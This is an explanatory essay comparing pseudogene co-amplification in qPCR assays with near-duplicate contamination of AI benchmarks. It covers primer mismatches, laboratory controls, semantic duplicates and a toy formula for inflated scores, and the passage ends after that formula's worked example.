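# Pseudogene co-amplification in PCR as an analogy for near-duplicate contamination of AI benchmarks

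## What do a PCR assay and an AI benchmark measure?

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) is a laboratory method for making many copies of one chosen stretch of DNA. Biologists also use it to measure how much of that stretch a sample held at the start, based on how quickly the copies accumulate. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Researchers use a model's score on it to judge how good the model is at some skill, such as arithmetic or programming.

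A PCR assay and an AI benchmark can both give results that are too high, apparently for the same reason. Many genes have pseudogenes, non-working copies elsewhere in the genome, and a PCR assay aimed at a gene sometimes copies its pseudogene as well. This co-amplification makes the assay overestimate how much of the gene the sample contains. Similarly, a language model may have trained on material that closely resembles a benchmark's questions, so its score may overstate the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. The idea that the second problem behaves like the first is a hypothesis, and testing it takes some knowledge of both PCR assays and benchmarks.

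### From a few DNA molecules to a number

PCR begins with a template, which is any DNA molecule that the reaction copies. The experimenter selects the stretch to copy by adding two primers, short synthetic pieces of DNA that bind to matching sequences at either end of the stretch and mark where copying starts. The tube also holds a heat-stable copying enzyme (DNA polymerase), nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA), and usually a fluorescent dye.

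The machine then heats and cools the tube over and over. Ruijter and van den Hoff (2025), in *Analysis of qPCR Data*, describe a typical cycle. At 95 °C the two strands of each DNA molecule come apart. The tube cools until the primers can bind their matching sequences, and at 72 °C the enzyme extends each primer into a full new strand. One double-stranded molecule has become two, and both serve as templates in the next cycle. Thirty perfect cycles turn a single molecule into about a billion. Real reactions fall somewhat short of doubling, and the fraction of templates copied per cycle is the amplification efficiency, written E, which runs from 0 to 1. (Ruijter and van den Hoff use the same letter for the growth factor per cycle, which runs from 1 to 2.)

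The machine can't count the starting molecules directly, so it tracks fluorescence, which rises as copies accumulate. In the early cycles, the fluorescence is too faint to distinguish from the background. It then grows exponentially until an ingredient starts to run out and the curve flattens. The final brightness is a poor guide to the starting amount because, according to the 2022 review *Real-Time Polymerase Chain Reaction*, samples that began with very different amounts of DNA can finish with rather similar amounts of product.

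Quantitative PCR (qPCR) measures the reaction while the DNA is still increasing exponentially. The analyst sets a brightness threshold within this phase and records the cycle at which each sample crosses it, called the quantification cycle or Cq. A sample that started with more of the target DNA crosses sooner. If one sample crosses at cycle 20 and another at cycle 23, and the copies doubled every cycle, the first began with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much of the target. At an efficiency of 0.9, the factor would be about 6.9. Ruijter and van den Hoff therefore object to the common habit of reporting Cq differences as though every reaction were perfectly efficient. A Cq also depends on the threshold, so it means little without the analysis settings.

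### Measuring a gene's activity

A cell carries nearly all its genes whether it uses them or not, so counting copies of a gene reveals little about the gene's activity. When a protein-coding gene is active, the cell transcribes it into messenger RNA (mRNA), the working copy from which it builds the protein. Biologists usually measure activity by the amount of mRNA. Because PCR copies DNA, they first use an enzyme called reverse transcriptase to make complementary DNA (cDNA) from the mRNA, then run PCR on the cDNA. This combined method, RT-PCR, is sensitive enough to detect the mRNA of a single cell, according to Sun, Li and colleagues (2012) in *Pseudogenes as Weaknesses of ACTB (Actb) and GAPDH (Gapdh)*.

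At that sensitivity, small differences in handling can affect the result. One tube may start with more RNA than another, or more of its RNA may be converted to cDNA. To correct for this, biologists also measure a reference gene in the same samples, chosen because they expect its activity to be the same in all of them. If the gene of interest reads four times as high in treated cells as in untreated ones, and the reference gene reads twice as high, the treated tube probably held twice as much material, and the real increase is twofold. Any error in the reference reading passes into every result divided by it. The 2023 paper *A Strategy for the Selection of RT-qPCR Reference Genes* lists ACTB and GAPDH among the most commonly used reference genes. ACTB encodes a protein of the cell's internal skeleton, and GAPDH encodes an enzyme that helps break down sugar. Sun and colleagues note that no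 reference gene in use is truly constant in all conditions.

Both genes also have many pseudogenes. Some are duplicates of a stretch of DNA that later mutations disabled. Others, called processed pseudogenes, come from mRNA. Most human genes contain introns, stretches that the cell cuts out when it makes the mRNA. Occasionally, a cell turns a finished mRNA back into DNA and inserts it somewhere in the genome. The insert usually lacks the control sequences that would switch it on. It also has no introns, so it can look very much like the cDNA that a biologist makes in a tube.

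Sun and colleagues searched the human and mouse genomes for such copies of standard reference genes. They found 64 pseudogenes of human ACTB, 67 of human GAPDH and 197 of mouse GAPDH, most of them without introns. HPRT1, a less popular reference gene, had three in humans. The counts depend on how similar a sequence must be to qualify. Sun and colleagues counted sequences that were more than 80% identical to the mRNA and also passed a similarity score, while an earlier study they cite found 56 for human GAPDH and 166 for mouse GAPDH. *Reporting quality of quantitative polymerase chain reaction (qPCR) methods in scientific publications* (Drude, Baselly and colleagues, 2026) lists the copying of unintended sequences among the things that can spoil a qPCR result, along with genomic DNA left over in the RNA sample, which makes a gene seem more active than it is.

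### Training a language model

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the process as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, including by removing some duplicates. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

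Developers then train the base model further to prepare it for use. In finetuning, they continue training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards the good ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences, while for mathematics and code a computer can often check the answer.

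Material that resembles a test can enter at any of these points. A web page in the pretraining data might discuss a test question, a finetuning set might contain a worked solution to a very similar one, and a reinforcement learning exercise might pose the same problem in other words. The finished model consists of weights and includes no list of the texts used to train it, so the only way to check whether a given problem was in the training data is to search that data, which most developers of leading models do not publish.

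### What a score is evidence of

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more test datasets together with a metric, the rule for scoring the model's outputs. Each item typically pairs an input with the desired output. In GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the input is a word problem and the desired output is a number, which the model's answer must match exactly. Programming benchmarks usually require the model's code to pass a set of test cases. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right, so 400 correct answers out of 500 is 80%.

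Those 500 problems are of interest mainly for what they suggest about problems outside the test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows a term from social science and calls a model's capability a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, one cannot measure directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. An opinion poll similarly uses a thousand answers to estimate the views of a whole electorate.

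For that to work, the sample has to be representative, and often it is not. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The competition's problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. In their review of 445 benchmarks, about one in eight took all its items from readily available datasets, and only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

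The model must also do about as well on the items in the sample as it would on the items left out. This condition is easier to overlook because we can mostly assume it holds for human exams. Even a perfectly representative set of problems is misleading if the model saw those problems, or close variants of them, in training.

### Contamination and its degrees

Contamination is the presence of test items, or material equivalent to them, in training data. The simplest form is the exact duplicate, a training example that contains a test item word for word apart from formatting. A near-duplicate closely resembles a test item without being identical. Near-duplicates vary widely in how much they could help a model. The kind that matters most is the semantic duplicate, which is worded differently but has a solution that is enough to solve the test item.

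*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a test item and its near-duplicate. The test item comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. It asks for a function that flattens a nested list (a list that contains other lists), so that [1, [2, [3, 4]]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. The near-duplicate is a Python function that does the same thing, with a short description of its input and output. It comes from Dolmino, part of the pretraining data of the openly documented model Olmo 3.

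The two programs use different methods. MBPP's reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. It removes elements from the end of the top list, puts any inner list it meets onto the stack, and reverses the collected elements when the stack is empty. The Dolmino function goes through the list from the front, calls itself on each inner list, and adds the result. The variable names and nearly every line differ, so a filter that looks for long runs of shared words would have very little to match. Yet a model that had learned to write the Dolmino function could pass the MBPP item by submitting it, because the test cases check only what the function returns.

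A training problem can be a near-duplicate of a test item without being a semantic duplicate. For example, a training problem might ask for a list flattened by one level only, so that [1, [2, [3, 4]]] becomes [1, 2, [3, 4]]. Its text might look more like the MBPP item than the Dolmino function does, but solving it would not be enough to solve the test item. A more general problem can qualify as a semantic duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example if its task includes the test task as a special case, or if it supplies the insight needed to solve the test problem. Deciding that takes judgement about the content of both problems, and careful people could disagree about some pairs.

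### A signal that does not show its source

The dye used in qPCR illustrates what a PCR assay and an AI benchmark have in common. SYBR Green, an inexpensive and simple option, inserts itself into any double-stranded DNA. The 2025 review *Diagnostic Assays for Avian Influenza Virus Surveillance and Monitoring in Poultry* points out that a signal can therefore appear when the primers bind a closely related sequence that was not the target. The curve still crosses the threshold and yields an ordinary Cq, so the Cq alone cannot distinguish the gene from its pseudogene.

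Accuracy has the same limitation. A correct program for flattening a list adds one item to the score, whether the model can handle unfamiliar list problems in general or has merely retained something like the Dolmino function. In both fields, the quantity of interest can't be observed directly, and the reading can include a contribution from a decoy, used here to mean anything that adds to a reading without being the thing measured.

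Taking more measurements of the same kind does not remove the inflation caused by pseudogenes or near-duplicates. With 500 independent items and a score of 80%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and 5,000 items would reduce it to about 0.6. If near-duplicates of the new items are just as common in the training data, the score will remain just as inflated despite the smaller standard error. Similarly, three repeats of a PCR assay that copies a pseudogene will agree closely, but all will be too high.

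No known publication, including those cited above, connects pseudogenes with benchmark contamination. Evidence for the comparison has to come from experiments on models.

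## How does a primer amplify a pseudogene, and how do biologists catch it?

A primer is usually about 20 nucleotides long, and it can bind to DNA that doesn't match it at one or two of them. A cooler or longer binding step makes this easier. The position of the mismatch matters because the enzyme that copies the DNA adds nucleotides to the primer's 3′ end, and it often fails to start if that end does not pair with the template. The 2024 paper *Exploring the Impact of Primer–Template Mismatches on PCR Performance of DNA Polymerases* compared 111 kinds of mismatch. With one enzyme, a single mismatch at the last base of the 3′ end left at most 4% of the normal amplification, and a mismatch at either of the two bases before it left at most 13%. The effect faded when the mismatch was more than four bases from the end.

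A pseudogene may have one mismatch where the forward primer binds. In the first cycle, the primer still binds to a few of the pseudogene molecules, and the enzyme extends it into a new strand that begins with the primer's sequence. In the second cycle, the reverse primer binds to this strand, and the enzyme copies it to the end, including the primer sequence. The resulting strand has a perfect binding site for the forward primer. From the third cycle onwards, its descendants can amplify as readily as copies of the real gene because they no longer carry the mismatch.

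The original pseudogene molecules stay in the tube and keep yielding a few new copies per cycle, but late copies have little time to multiply. If each copy, once made, doubles every cycle, about half of the pseudogene's final product descends from copies made in cycle one, a quarter from cycle two and an eighth from cycle three. A mismatch therefore acts like a single reduction in the number of starting pseudogene molecules.

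Boyle, Dallaire and MacKay (2009), in *Evaluation of the impact of single nucleotide polymorphisms and primer mismatches*, measured this discount. They amplified each of three versions of one white spruce gene with 24 primer pairs, of which 6 matched it perfectly and 18 had a mismatch in one or both primers. Starting amounts ranged from 50 to 50 million molecules. The mismatched pairs reached nearly the same amplification efficiency as the perfect ones, but their curves rose later, as though the tube had held fewer molecules to begin with. For each pair, the shortfall was nearly the same fraction at every starting amount. One would expect this if a mismatched primer has a fixed chance of starting a copy from an original molecule and works normally afterwards.

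How much a mismatch lowered the count depended heavily on the reagents. For one version of the gene, when the forward primer had a mismatch near its 3′ end, about 2% of the molecules were counted with one commercial reaction mix and 40% with another. With a mismatch in the middle of the primer, the fractions were 20% and 79%, and a mismatch near the 5′ end made no clear difference. When both primers had a mismatch, the fractions multiplied. Two primers that each let through about 2% should together let through about 0.04%, and Boyle and colleagues measured 0.05%.

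So an assay using the same pair of primers can count almost none of a decoy in one laboratory and almost half of it in another. Even a small fraction may distort the result if the decoy is plentiful. As Boyle and colleagues point out, an assay that counts one decoy in a thousand gives the same reading for 10,000 decoys as for 10 targets.

Copying enzymes that proofread complicate this account because they can trim a mismatched base from the end of the primer and replace it with one that fits the template, a process that *Dissecting and tuning primer editing by proofreading polymerases* (2021) examines. The copies then carry the pseudogene's base instead of the primer's, so the mismatch returns in every cycle, but the editing also makes it less of an obstacle. Ordinary Taq polymerase can't proofread.

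### How much a decoy adds to the reading

Suppose a reaction starts with T molecules of the target and D molecules of the decoy, with amplification efficiencies E_T and E_D. After n cycles the amount of product is

T(1 + E_T)^n + D(1 + E_D)^n

Dividing this by the target's own product gives the relative error, here the factor by which the total overstates the target:

1 + (D/T) × ((1 + E_D)/(1 + E_T))^n

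If the two efficiencies are equal, the last bracket is 1 after any number of cycles, so the factor stays at 1 + D/T and exponential growth alone does not make the bias worse. With 1,000 decoys and 10,000 targets, the total is 10% too high after both 5 and 25 cycles. Kebschull and Zador (2015) likewise note in *Sources of PCR-induced distortions in high-throughput sequencing data sets* that perfect doubling preserves the proportions of the starting mixture.

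If the target and the decoy amplify with different efficiencies, their ratio changes quickly. If the target grows 1.9-fold per cycle and the decoy 1.8-fold, the ratio of decoy to target falls by about 5% each cycle, to about half its starting value after 12 cycles and about a fifth after 30. In a mixture that began with equal numbers of each, counting both as target would overstate the target twofold at the start but by only 20% after 30 cycles. If the two rates were swapped, the decoy would gain about fivefold relative to the target over those 30 cycles. The error also depends on when a sample crosses the threshold, so two samples with the same proportion of decoy can give readings with different errors.

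The spruce experiment suggests equal efficiencies for pseudogenes, with D replaced by the fraction of decoys that the primers manage to start on. The sequence between the primers can also matter. Gimpel, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting sequence-specific amplification efficiency in multi-template PCR with deep learning*, amplified 12,000 random DNA sequences that all had the same primer sites. About 2% of them amplified very poorly, some so badly that their share of the mixture halved every three cycles. They traced much of this to short sequences near the primer sites that let a strand fold back and prime itself. A pseudogene that closely resembles its parent gene probably differs from it much less in this respect than random sequences differ from one another, so equal efficiency seems a reasonable first assumption.

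In *Estimating and mitigating amplification bias in qualitative and quantitative arthropod metabarcoding*, Krehenwinkel, Wolf and colleagues (2017) tested whether running fewer cycles reduces bias, as it should if bias builds up with each cycle. They amplified mixtures of DNA from 43 kinds of arthropod for 4, 8, 16 or 32 cycles with gene-specific primers, then completed the amplification with a second pair that fitted every product equally well. Reducing the number of gene-specific cycles had little effect on the distortion, but they could partly correct it with factors calibrated on mixtures of known composition. The result is consistent with a bias that arises mostly in the first few cycles. It is also consistent with some animals carrying more copies of the gene than others, an explanation that Krehenwinkel and colleagues raise.

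All these formulas describe averages. When Kebschull and Zador amplified about 5,000 DNA molecules, each with a unique sequence, chance was the main reason that some ended up more abundant than others. A molecule that is not copied in the first cycle finishes with roughly half as many descendants as one that is. The effect of chance averages out across thousands of decoys but may not across a handful.

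### Twenty leftover genomes

RNA samples usually contain traces of the cell's genomic DNA, and even a little can cause problems with the mouse reference gene Gapdh, which has 197 pseudogenes. Sun and colleagues note that each leftover genome could in theory supply 198 templates, one from the gene and one from each pseudogene.

A sample might contain 10,000 true copies of Gapdh cDNA and 20 leftover genomes, about as much DNA as in ten ordinary cells. The genomes can add as many as 20 × 198 = 3,960 extra templates. At that maximum, the assay reads 13,960 copies instead of 10,000, about 40% too high, and the sample crosses the threshold about half a cycle early, a shift that is easy to overlook. Dividing another gene's reading by this one then gives a result 28% too low, since 10,000/13,960 is about 0.72.

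The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every copy amplifies as well as the cDNA. Many of the 197 pseudogenes will have mismatches where the primers bind, and Sun and colleagues add that genomic DNA is generally harder to amplify because its long, tightly wound molecules don't come apart as easily. If 40% of the extra templates amplified, the reading would be 16% too high, and if 2% did, it would be less than 1% too high. The error also depends on the amount of true cDNA. With 100,000 copies instead of 10,000, even the worst-case error is only 4%, so the error is largest for small samples and for cells in which the gene is not very active.

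An inflated reading can still lead to a correct conclusion. Most studies compare samples, and if the treated and untreated cells both have Gapdh readings that are 40% too high, the error cancels. The comparison goes wrong when the contamination differs between samples. If the untreated sample contained the 20 genomes and the treated sample contained none, a gene whose activity had not changed would appear to rise 1.4-fold with treatment.

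### Errors on record

Sun and colleagues tested primers for ACTB and GAPDH from other researchers' papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. They used in silico PCR, in which a program searches a genome for places where both primers of a pair could bind close enough together to give a product. Every pair they tried matched pseudogenes and, according to the program, would amplify them. They do not say how many pairs they tried. Their result shows only that the primers could amplify pseudogenes, and they left it to the original authors to determine whether any published conclusion was wrong.

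Walder, Wattiez and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of four reference genes for quantitative mRNA expression studies*, ran the same kind of search with a published primer pair for rat Gapdh, which should yield a 100-base-pair product. The program found 53 products of exactly that length and 18 more between 75 and 120 base pairs long. Other published Gapdh primers gave similar results. Walder and colleagues also reviewed 260 papers that used qPCR to study pain in rats. Of these, 216 relied on a single reference gene, which was Gapdh in 104 of them.

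A computer search can only predict what the primers will copy, but laboratory work on cats confirmed the problem. An earlier report had suggested that the cat genome contains just one GAPDH pseudogene, so some laboratories used a GAPDH assay to count cat cells, because one copy per genome would make the number of copies a good measure of the number of cells. Helfer-Hungerbuehler, Widmer and Hofmann-Lehmann (2013), in *GAPDH Pseudogenes and the Quantification of Feline Genomic DNA Equivalents*, amplified the region from two cats and sequenced 15 of the products. They found 11 different sequences, which were 82% to 96% identical to the gene's mRNA. They recommended counting cells by the albumin gene, which appears only once in the cat genome.

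The same mechanism can make DNA barcoding count species that do not exist. Barcoding identifies animals by a short stretch of COI, a gene in the separate DNA of the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Over evolutionary time, pieces of mitochondrial DNA have entered the main genome in the nucleus, where they no longer function and slowly diverge from the original. If the primers copy one of these pieces, the result can look like another species' barcode. Hojun Song and colleagues described the problem in grasshoppers and cave crayfish in 2008. The error could inflate a species count by more than several hundred percent, according to BYU's announcement of the work, *DNA barcoding in danger of ’ringing up’ wrong species*.

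A much larger survey suggests a smaller effect, at least for long barcodes. Hebert, Bock and Prosser (2023), in *Interrogating 1000 insect genomes for NUMTs*, searched the genomes of 1,002 insect species for nuclear copies of the barcode region and found between 0 and 443 per species. They estimated that these copies could raise the apparent number of species by up to 22% with the standard 658-base-pair barcode, and could double it with a 150-base-pair one. Short barcodes are more affected because many of the nuclear copies are fragments, and a short product fits inside more of them. Actual surveys may be less affected than these estimates suggest. In the 2015 study *Implications of Hybridization, NUMTs, and Overlooked Diversity for DNA Barcoding*, nuclear copies made up only 0.9% of the sequences from Eurasian ground squirrels.

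In all these cases the decoy was DNA. But cells also make RNA from active pseudogenes, and reverse transcriptase turns that RNA into cDNA along with the rest. Sun and colleagues warn that researchers have sometimes mistaken a pseudogene's activity for that of a gene that was switched off. They cite other groups' findings that pseudogenes of OCT4, a gene typical of embryonic stem cells, were active in several kinds of tumour. This error is worse than a reading 40% too high, because it can suggest that a cancer contains stem-like cells when OCT4 itself is silent.

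A pseudogene can also lower a reading. Lyng, Lænkholm and colleagues (2008), in *Identification of genes for normalization of real-time RT-PCR data in breast carcinomas*, diluted cDNA from breast cancer cells step by step, once in water and once in genomic DNA, and recorded how many extra cycles each tenfold dilution required. For TBP and PUM1, two genes for which they had found no pseudogenes, the genomic DNA made almost no difference. For RPLP0, which has pseudogenes, the number rose from 3.6 cycles in water to 5.7 in genomic DNA, and for ACTB it rose from 3.5 to 4.9. Lyng and colleagues express this as a fall in growth per cycle from 1.9-fold to 1.5-fold for RPLP0 and from 1.9-fold to 1.6-fold for ACTB.

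Their explanation is that the primers bound to the pseudogenes and the enzyme extended them there, which used up the primers without producing a detectable signal. The growth figures need careful interpretation because each dilution in genomic DNA also raised the proportion of decoy to target. The measured slope therefore reflects this increasing interference as well as any true change in efficiency. The direction of the error is clear enough, though. A sample with a lot of leftover DNA would cross the threshold too late, making the reference gene seem less active than it was and every gene normalised to it seem more active. This is the reverse of what happens in the Gapdh example.

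### Controls that contain only the decoy

Biologists can destroy the leftover DNA with DNase, an enzyme that digests DNA but not RNA. Lyng and colleagues consider this step essential for RPLP0 and ACTB. But Sun and colleagues found it hard to remove every trace of DNA, and DNase does not remove RNA from an active pseudogene. Javadirad, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020), in *The pseudogene problem and RT-qPCR data normalization; SYMPK*, add that treating the sample and then deactivating the enzyme can degrade the RNA the assay is meant to measure. Biologists therefore need ways to tell whether a pseudogene still contributes to the reading.

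Biologists can run the assay on material that contains the decoy but not the target, so any signal must come from the decoy. The most common control of this type repeats the reaction on the same RNA sample but leaves out the reverse transcriptase. No cDNA forms without that enzyme, so anything the primers amplify was already present as DNA.

This control also shows how large the problem is. In the Gapdh example, the tube without reverse transcriptase would hold 3,960 templates and the complete reaction 13,960. With perfect doubling, the control would cross the threshold less than two cycles after the complete reaction, an alarmingly small gap. A gap of seven cycles would mean that leftover DNA accounted for less than 1% of the reading. The control's one large limitation is that it cannot detect an active pseudogene, because the pseudogene's RNA also stays unconverted.

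Another control uses purified genomic DNA as the template. It tests the primers rather than the sample, by showing whether they can copy pseudogenes at all. Sun and colleagues propose running it routinely. Biologists usually check their primers by separating the products by length on a gel and looking for unexpected bands. This can miss a processed pseudogene, because its product is about the same length as the one from cDNA and the two bands overlap. A second lane, with the product from genomic DNA, reveals the problem. In their test, Sun and colleagues found that their human GAPDH primers gave a product of the expected length only from cDNA. Their mouse Actb primers also gave a fuzzy band of roughly the right length from genomic DNA, probably a mixture of products from the gene itself and several pseudogenes.

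A band of the right length in the genomic lane is informative, but an empty lane is inconclusive, partly because genomic DNA amplifies less readily. In the breast cancer experiment, neither the RPLP0 nor the ACTB assay gave any signal with genomic DNA alone, yet both lost efficiency when excess genomic DNA was present alongside the cDNA. Detecting this competition requires testing a mixture of the two, as Lyng and colleagues did with their dilution series.

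### Measurements that leave the decoy out

The other approach is to measure the target with an assay that the pseudogene cannot affect. This provides a better reading, whereas a control containing only the pseudogene can show that the original reading is wrong but not replace it. If a researcher runs both the specific assay and the doubtful one on the same sample, the difference between the readings also estimates how much the pseudogene added.

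The usual method is to place the primers where the gene's mRNA differs from its pseudogenes. Sun and colleagues begin by searching the genome for sequences that resemble the mRNA and lining them up against it. How well this works depends on the gene:

- The three pseudogenes of human HPRT1 all lack the first 192 nucleotides of the mRNA and a stretch further along, which leaves room for one primer in each gap.
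- Human GAPDH has a single unique region, the first 26 nucleotides. Sun and colleagues put one primer there and the other where most of the pseudogenes have mismatches.
- Human ACTB has no unique stretch long enough for a primer, so the best they could do was choose the sites with the most mismatches.
- Some pseudogenes of mouse Gapdh are almost identical to the mRNA along its whole length, and they concluded that no primer could tell them apart.

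For a gene like mouse Gapdh, a practical solution is to measure a different gene. In a thyroid cancer study, Javadirad and colleagues compared eight candidate reference genes using software that ranks genes by how steady their readings are across samples. The best combination was ACTB with SYMPK, which has no known pseudogenes. Although the pair scored better, they recommended SYMPK alone because they did not trust the ACTB readings. This seems right, because the software cannot detect where a signal comes from, and a pseudogene present in similar amounts in every sample could even make a reading look steadier.

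Another popular design, about which there is some disagreement, uses a primer that straddles the junction between two exons, the stretches of a gene that remain in the mRNA. In the gene itself, an intron splits the primer's binding site, so the primer binds poorly there. Javadirad and colleagues recommend such primers as a way to avoid genomic DNA. But a processed pseudogene has no introns, so it contains the same junction as the mRNA. Both Sun and colleagues and Lyng and colleagues warn that designs which rely on introns do not protect against processed pseudogenes. A primer across a junction reliably excludes only the ordinary gene. It excludes a processed pseudogene when the pseudogene's sequence also differs from the mRNA's at the junction, as Walder and colleagues apparently achieved for rat Hprt1. Their in silico search for that primer pair found no product anywhere in the genome.

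Biologists can sometimes avoid pseudogenes by starting from RNA. Nuclear copies of mitochondrial genes generally produce no RNA, so this should give the true mitochondrial sequence. *Occurrence of mitochondrial CO1 pseudogenes in Neocalanus plumchrus (Crustacea)*, a 2017 study of small marine crustaceans, found that sequencing cDNA, which is copied from RNA, generally gave one version of the barcode gene per animal, while genomic DNA from the species *Neocalanus plumchrus* gave many.

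### Looking at the product itself

In silico PCR costs almost nothing and can rule out bad primers before anyone orders them, but its results depend on the genome in the database and on how many mismatches the program allows. Sun and colleagues point out that mouse strains differ considerably in their DNA, so primers that avoid pseudogenes in the reference genome may still amplify one in the strain being tested. The program also cannot predict how strongly a mismatched site will amplify. In the spruce experiment, this varied twentyfold with the reaction mix.

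After the last cycle, the machine can also record a melting curve. It slowly warms the dyed product, and the fluorescence drops when the two strands separate. Products of different length or composition tend to separate at different temperatures, so a second drop suggests a second product. This is a quick way to find an unrelated by-product, but it is much less effective at detecting a close pseudogene, which may differ from the target by only a few bases and melt at almost the same temperature.

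Sequencing the products is slower but far more informative, as the eleven sequences from the two cats showed. It is also the only way Sun and colleagues could think of to find out whether a gene's many pseudogenes are active in a given tissue. That would mean sequencing many individual products made from cDNA for every tissue and condition, which they considered impractical for ACTB and GAPDH.

Valadan, Hedayatizadeh-Omran and colleagues (2015), in *Data supporting the design and evaluation of a universal primer pair*, applied several of these checks to an HPRT1 assay. They chose primer sites at exon junctions where the mRNA also differs from the pseudogenes. In every cell line tested, the primers gave the expected product from cDNA and none from genomic DNA. The melting curve showed a single product, and sequencing confirmed that it was HPRT1. None of these results would have been convincing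 alone, but the checks fail in different ways, and an amplified pseudogene would have had to go undetected by all of them.

Barcoding projects produce too many sequences to inspect by hand, so software filters them. A working COI gene encodes a protein, whereas a nuclear copy may have picked up mutations that would cut the protein short. In *Profile hidden Markov model sequence analysis can help remove putative pseudogenes*, Porter and Hajibabaei (2021) built a filter that detects such mutations and sequences that fit a statistical model of the gene poorly. On a test set from ten species, it caught 73% of the nuclear copies and wrongly discarded about 10% of the real genes.

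The filter did worse in some of Porter and Hajibabaei's simulations. With barcodes of half the length, it caught between 6% and 87% of the decoys, depending on the type of mutation and which half of the barcode remained. When they doubled the share of decoys in a set of full-length barcodes from 19% to 38%, it caught none, probably because it flags sequences that stand out from the rest, and common decoys don't. Recent copies with little damage are hard to detect with any method of this kind. Hebert and colleagues found that about a third of the nuclear copies in their insect genomes had none of the telltale mutations.

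The MIQE guidelines, first published in 2009 and revised as MIQE 2.0 in 2025, list the minimum information that a paper using qPCR should report. The 2009 version includes analytical specificity, meaning that an assay detects the right sequence and not others in the sample, but Boyle and colleagues noted that it did not describe how to determine this. They suggested measuring what fraction of target molecules an assay counts, and what fraction of each known decoy's molecules. Readers could then work out how many decoy molecules would spoil a result.

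## What would it mean for the same bias to affect an AI benchmark?

If near-duplicates distort a benchmark the way pseudogenes distort a PCR assay, each part of the assay should have a counterpart that does the same job.

| PCR assay | AI benchmark | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Primer | Test item | Draws a response from whatever matches it |
| Target template | Intended skill | Should be the only source of the reading |
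| Pseudogene | What the model retained from a near-duplicate | Decoy |
| Total product | Score | Reading |
| PCR cycles | Repetitions in training | Produce more of the decoy |

The total product matches the score closely, but the target template matches the intended skill only loosely. One could in principle count the molecules of ACTB cDNA in the tube, but a skill is harder to define. In the definition that Eriksson and colleagues adopt, a benchmark's data and metric represent a task or capability because a community of researchers treats them that way. Those researchers could disagree about whether knowing a standard method for flattening lists is part of programming skill.

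PCR copies the pseudogene during the measurement, whereas a model goes through its training data, including any repetitions, before it is tested. Test items also don't cause the training in the way that primers cause the copying. These differences make the problem harder to investigate in a model. A biologist who suspects a pseudogene can change the reaction and run it again. A researcher can reword the test items, but this doesn't remove what the model retained from training. The closest equivalent to a reaction without the pseudogene is a second model trained without the near-duplicates.

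Because exposure to the test set comes first, later training can also weaken its effect, whereas extra PCR cycles never remove a pseudogene's copies from the tube. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text that included copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They then finetuned the models on MATH's separate training problems. After finetuning, models trained on more than ten copies of the test set were worse at predicting its solutions than before, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised.

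### What an analogy can establish

The philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy contains the properties they share, such as mass, and the negative analogy contains the differences, such as colour, which only billiard balls have. The neutral analogy contains whatever is still unsettled, such as whether molecules scatter off one another the way billiard balls do. It is the most useful part for research because researchers can use it to decide what to test.

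PCR and benchmarks are similar in that both produce a single total that something other than the target can add to. One difference between them is timing. For most other features, such as how the distortion responds to repetition, we still don't know whether the two are alike.

Hesse also proposed conditions for a good argument by analogy. In the familiar system, the feature being carried over should be causally connected to the known similarities, and the other system should not lack anything essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* considers these conditions too strict as general rules. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted from them that pointed rods would attract lightning, though he knew of no cause linking those features to the attraction. Still,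 the causal condition is a sensible guide to which predictions deserve more trust.

Even a good analogy may be no more than a reason to do the experiment. Hesse thought that some analogies could raise the probability of a hypothesis, as evidence does. Another philosopher, Paul Bartha, argues that the facts behind an analogy are already part of what we know, so pointing out the resemblance adds no new evidence.

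The comparison with pseudogenes could rest on a real resemblance and still lead to a false conclusion. John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* gives an example from physics. Heat passes from hot places to colder ones much as a fluid would, and this led scientists to conclude that heat was a substance whose total amount never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown this conclusion was false, because heat and work can be converted into each other. Norton observes that scientists treat their important analogies as factual matters to explore empirically, and the comparison with pseudogenes needs the same treatment.

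### A formula for the inflated score

A simple formula makes the comparison precise enough to test. It is an illustration devised for this purpose and does not come from the literature. Suppose a model solves a benchmark item by skill with probability s. When skill fails, something the model retained from training may still supply the answer. Let d be the share of items with a near-duplicate in the training data, and r the chance that the near-duplicate rescues an item the model would otherwise fail. Let g be the corresponding chance for an item without a near-duplicate. The expected score A is then

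A = s + (1 − s)[d·r + (1 − d)·g]

If s = 0.60, d = 0.5, r = 0.4 and g = 0, the model solves 60 out of 100 items by skill. Of the 40 it would otherwise fail, 20 have a near-duplicate, which lets the model answer 8 of those 20 correctly. The score is 0.68, which is 8 percentage points too high.

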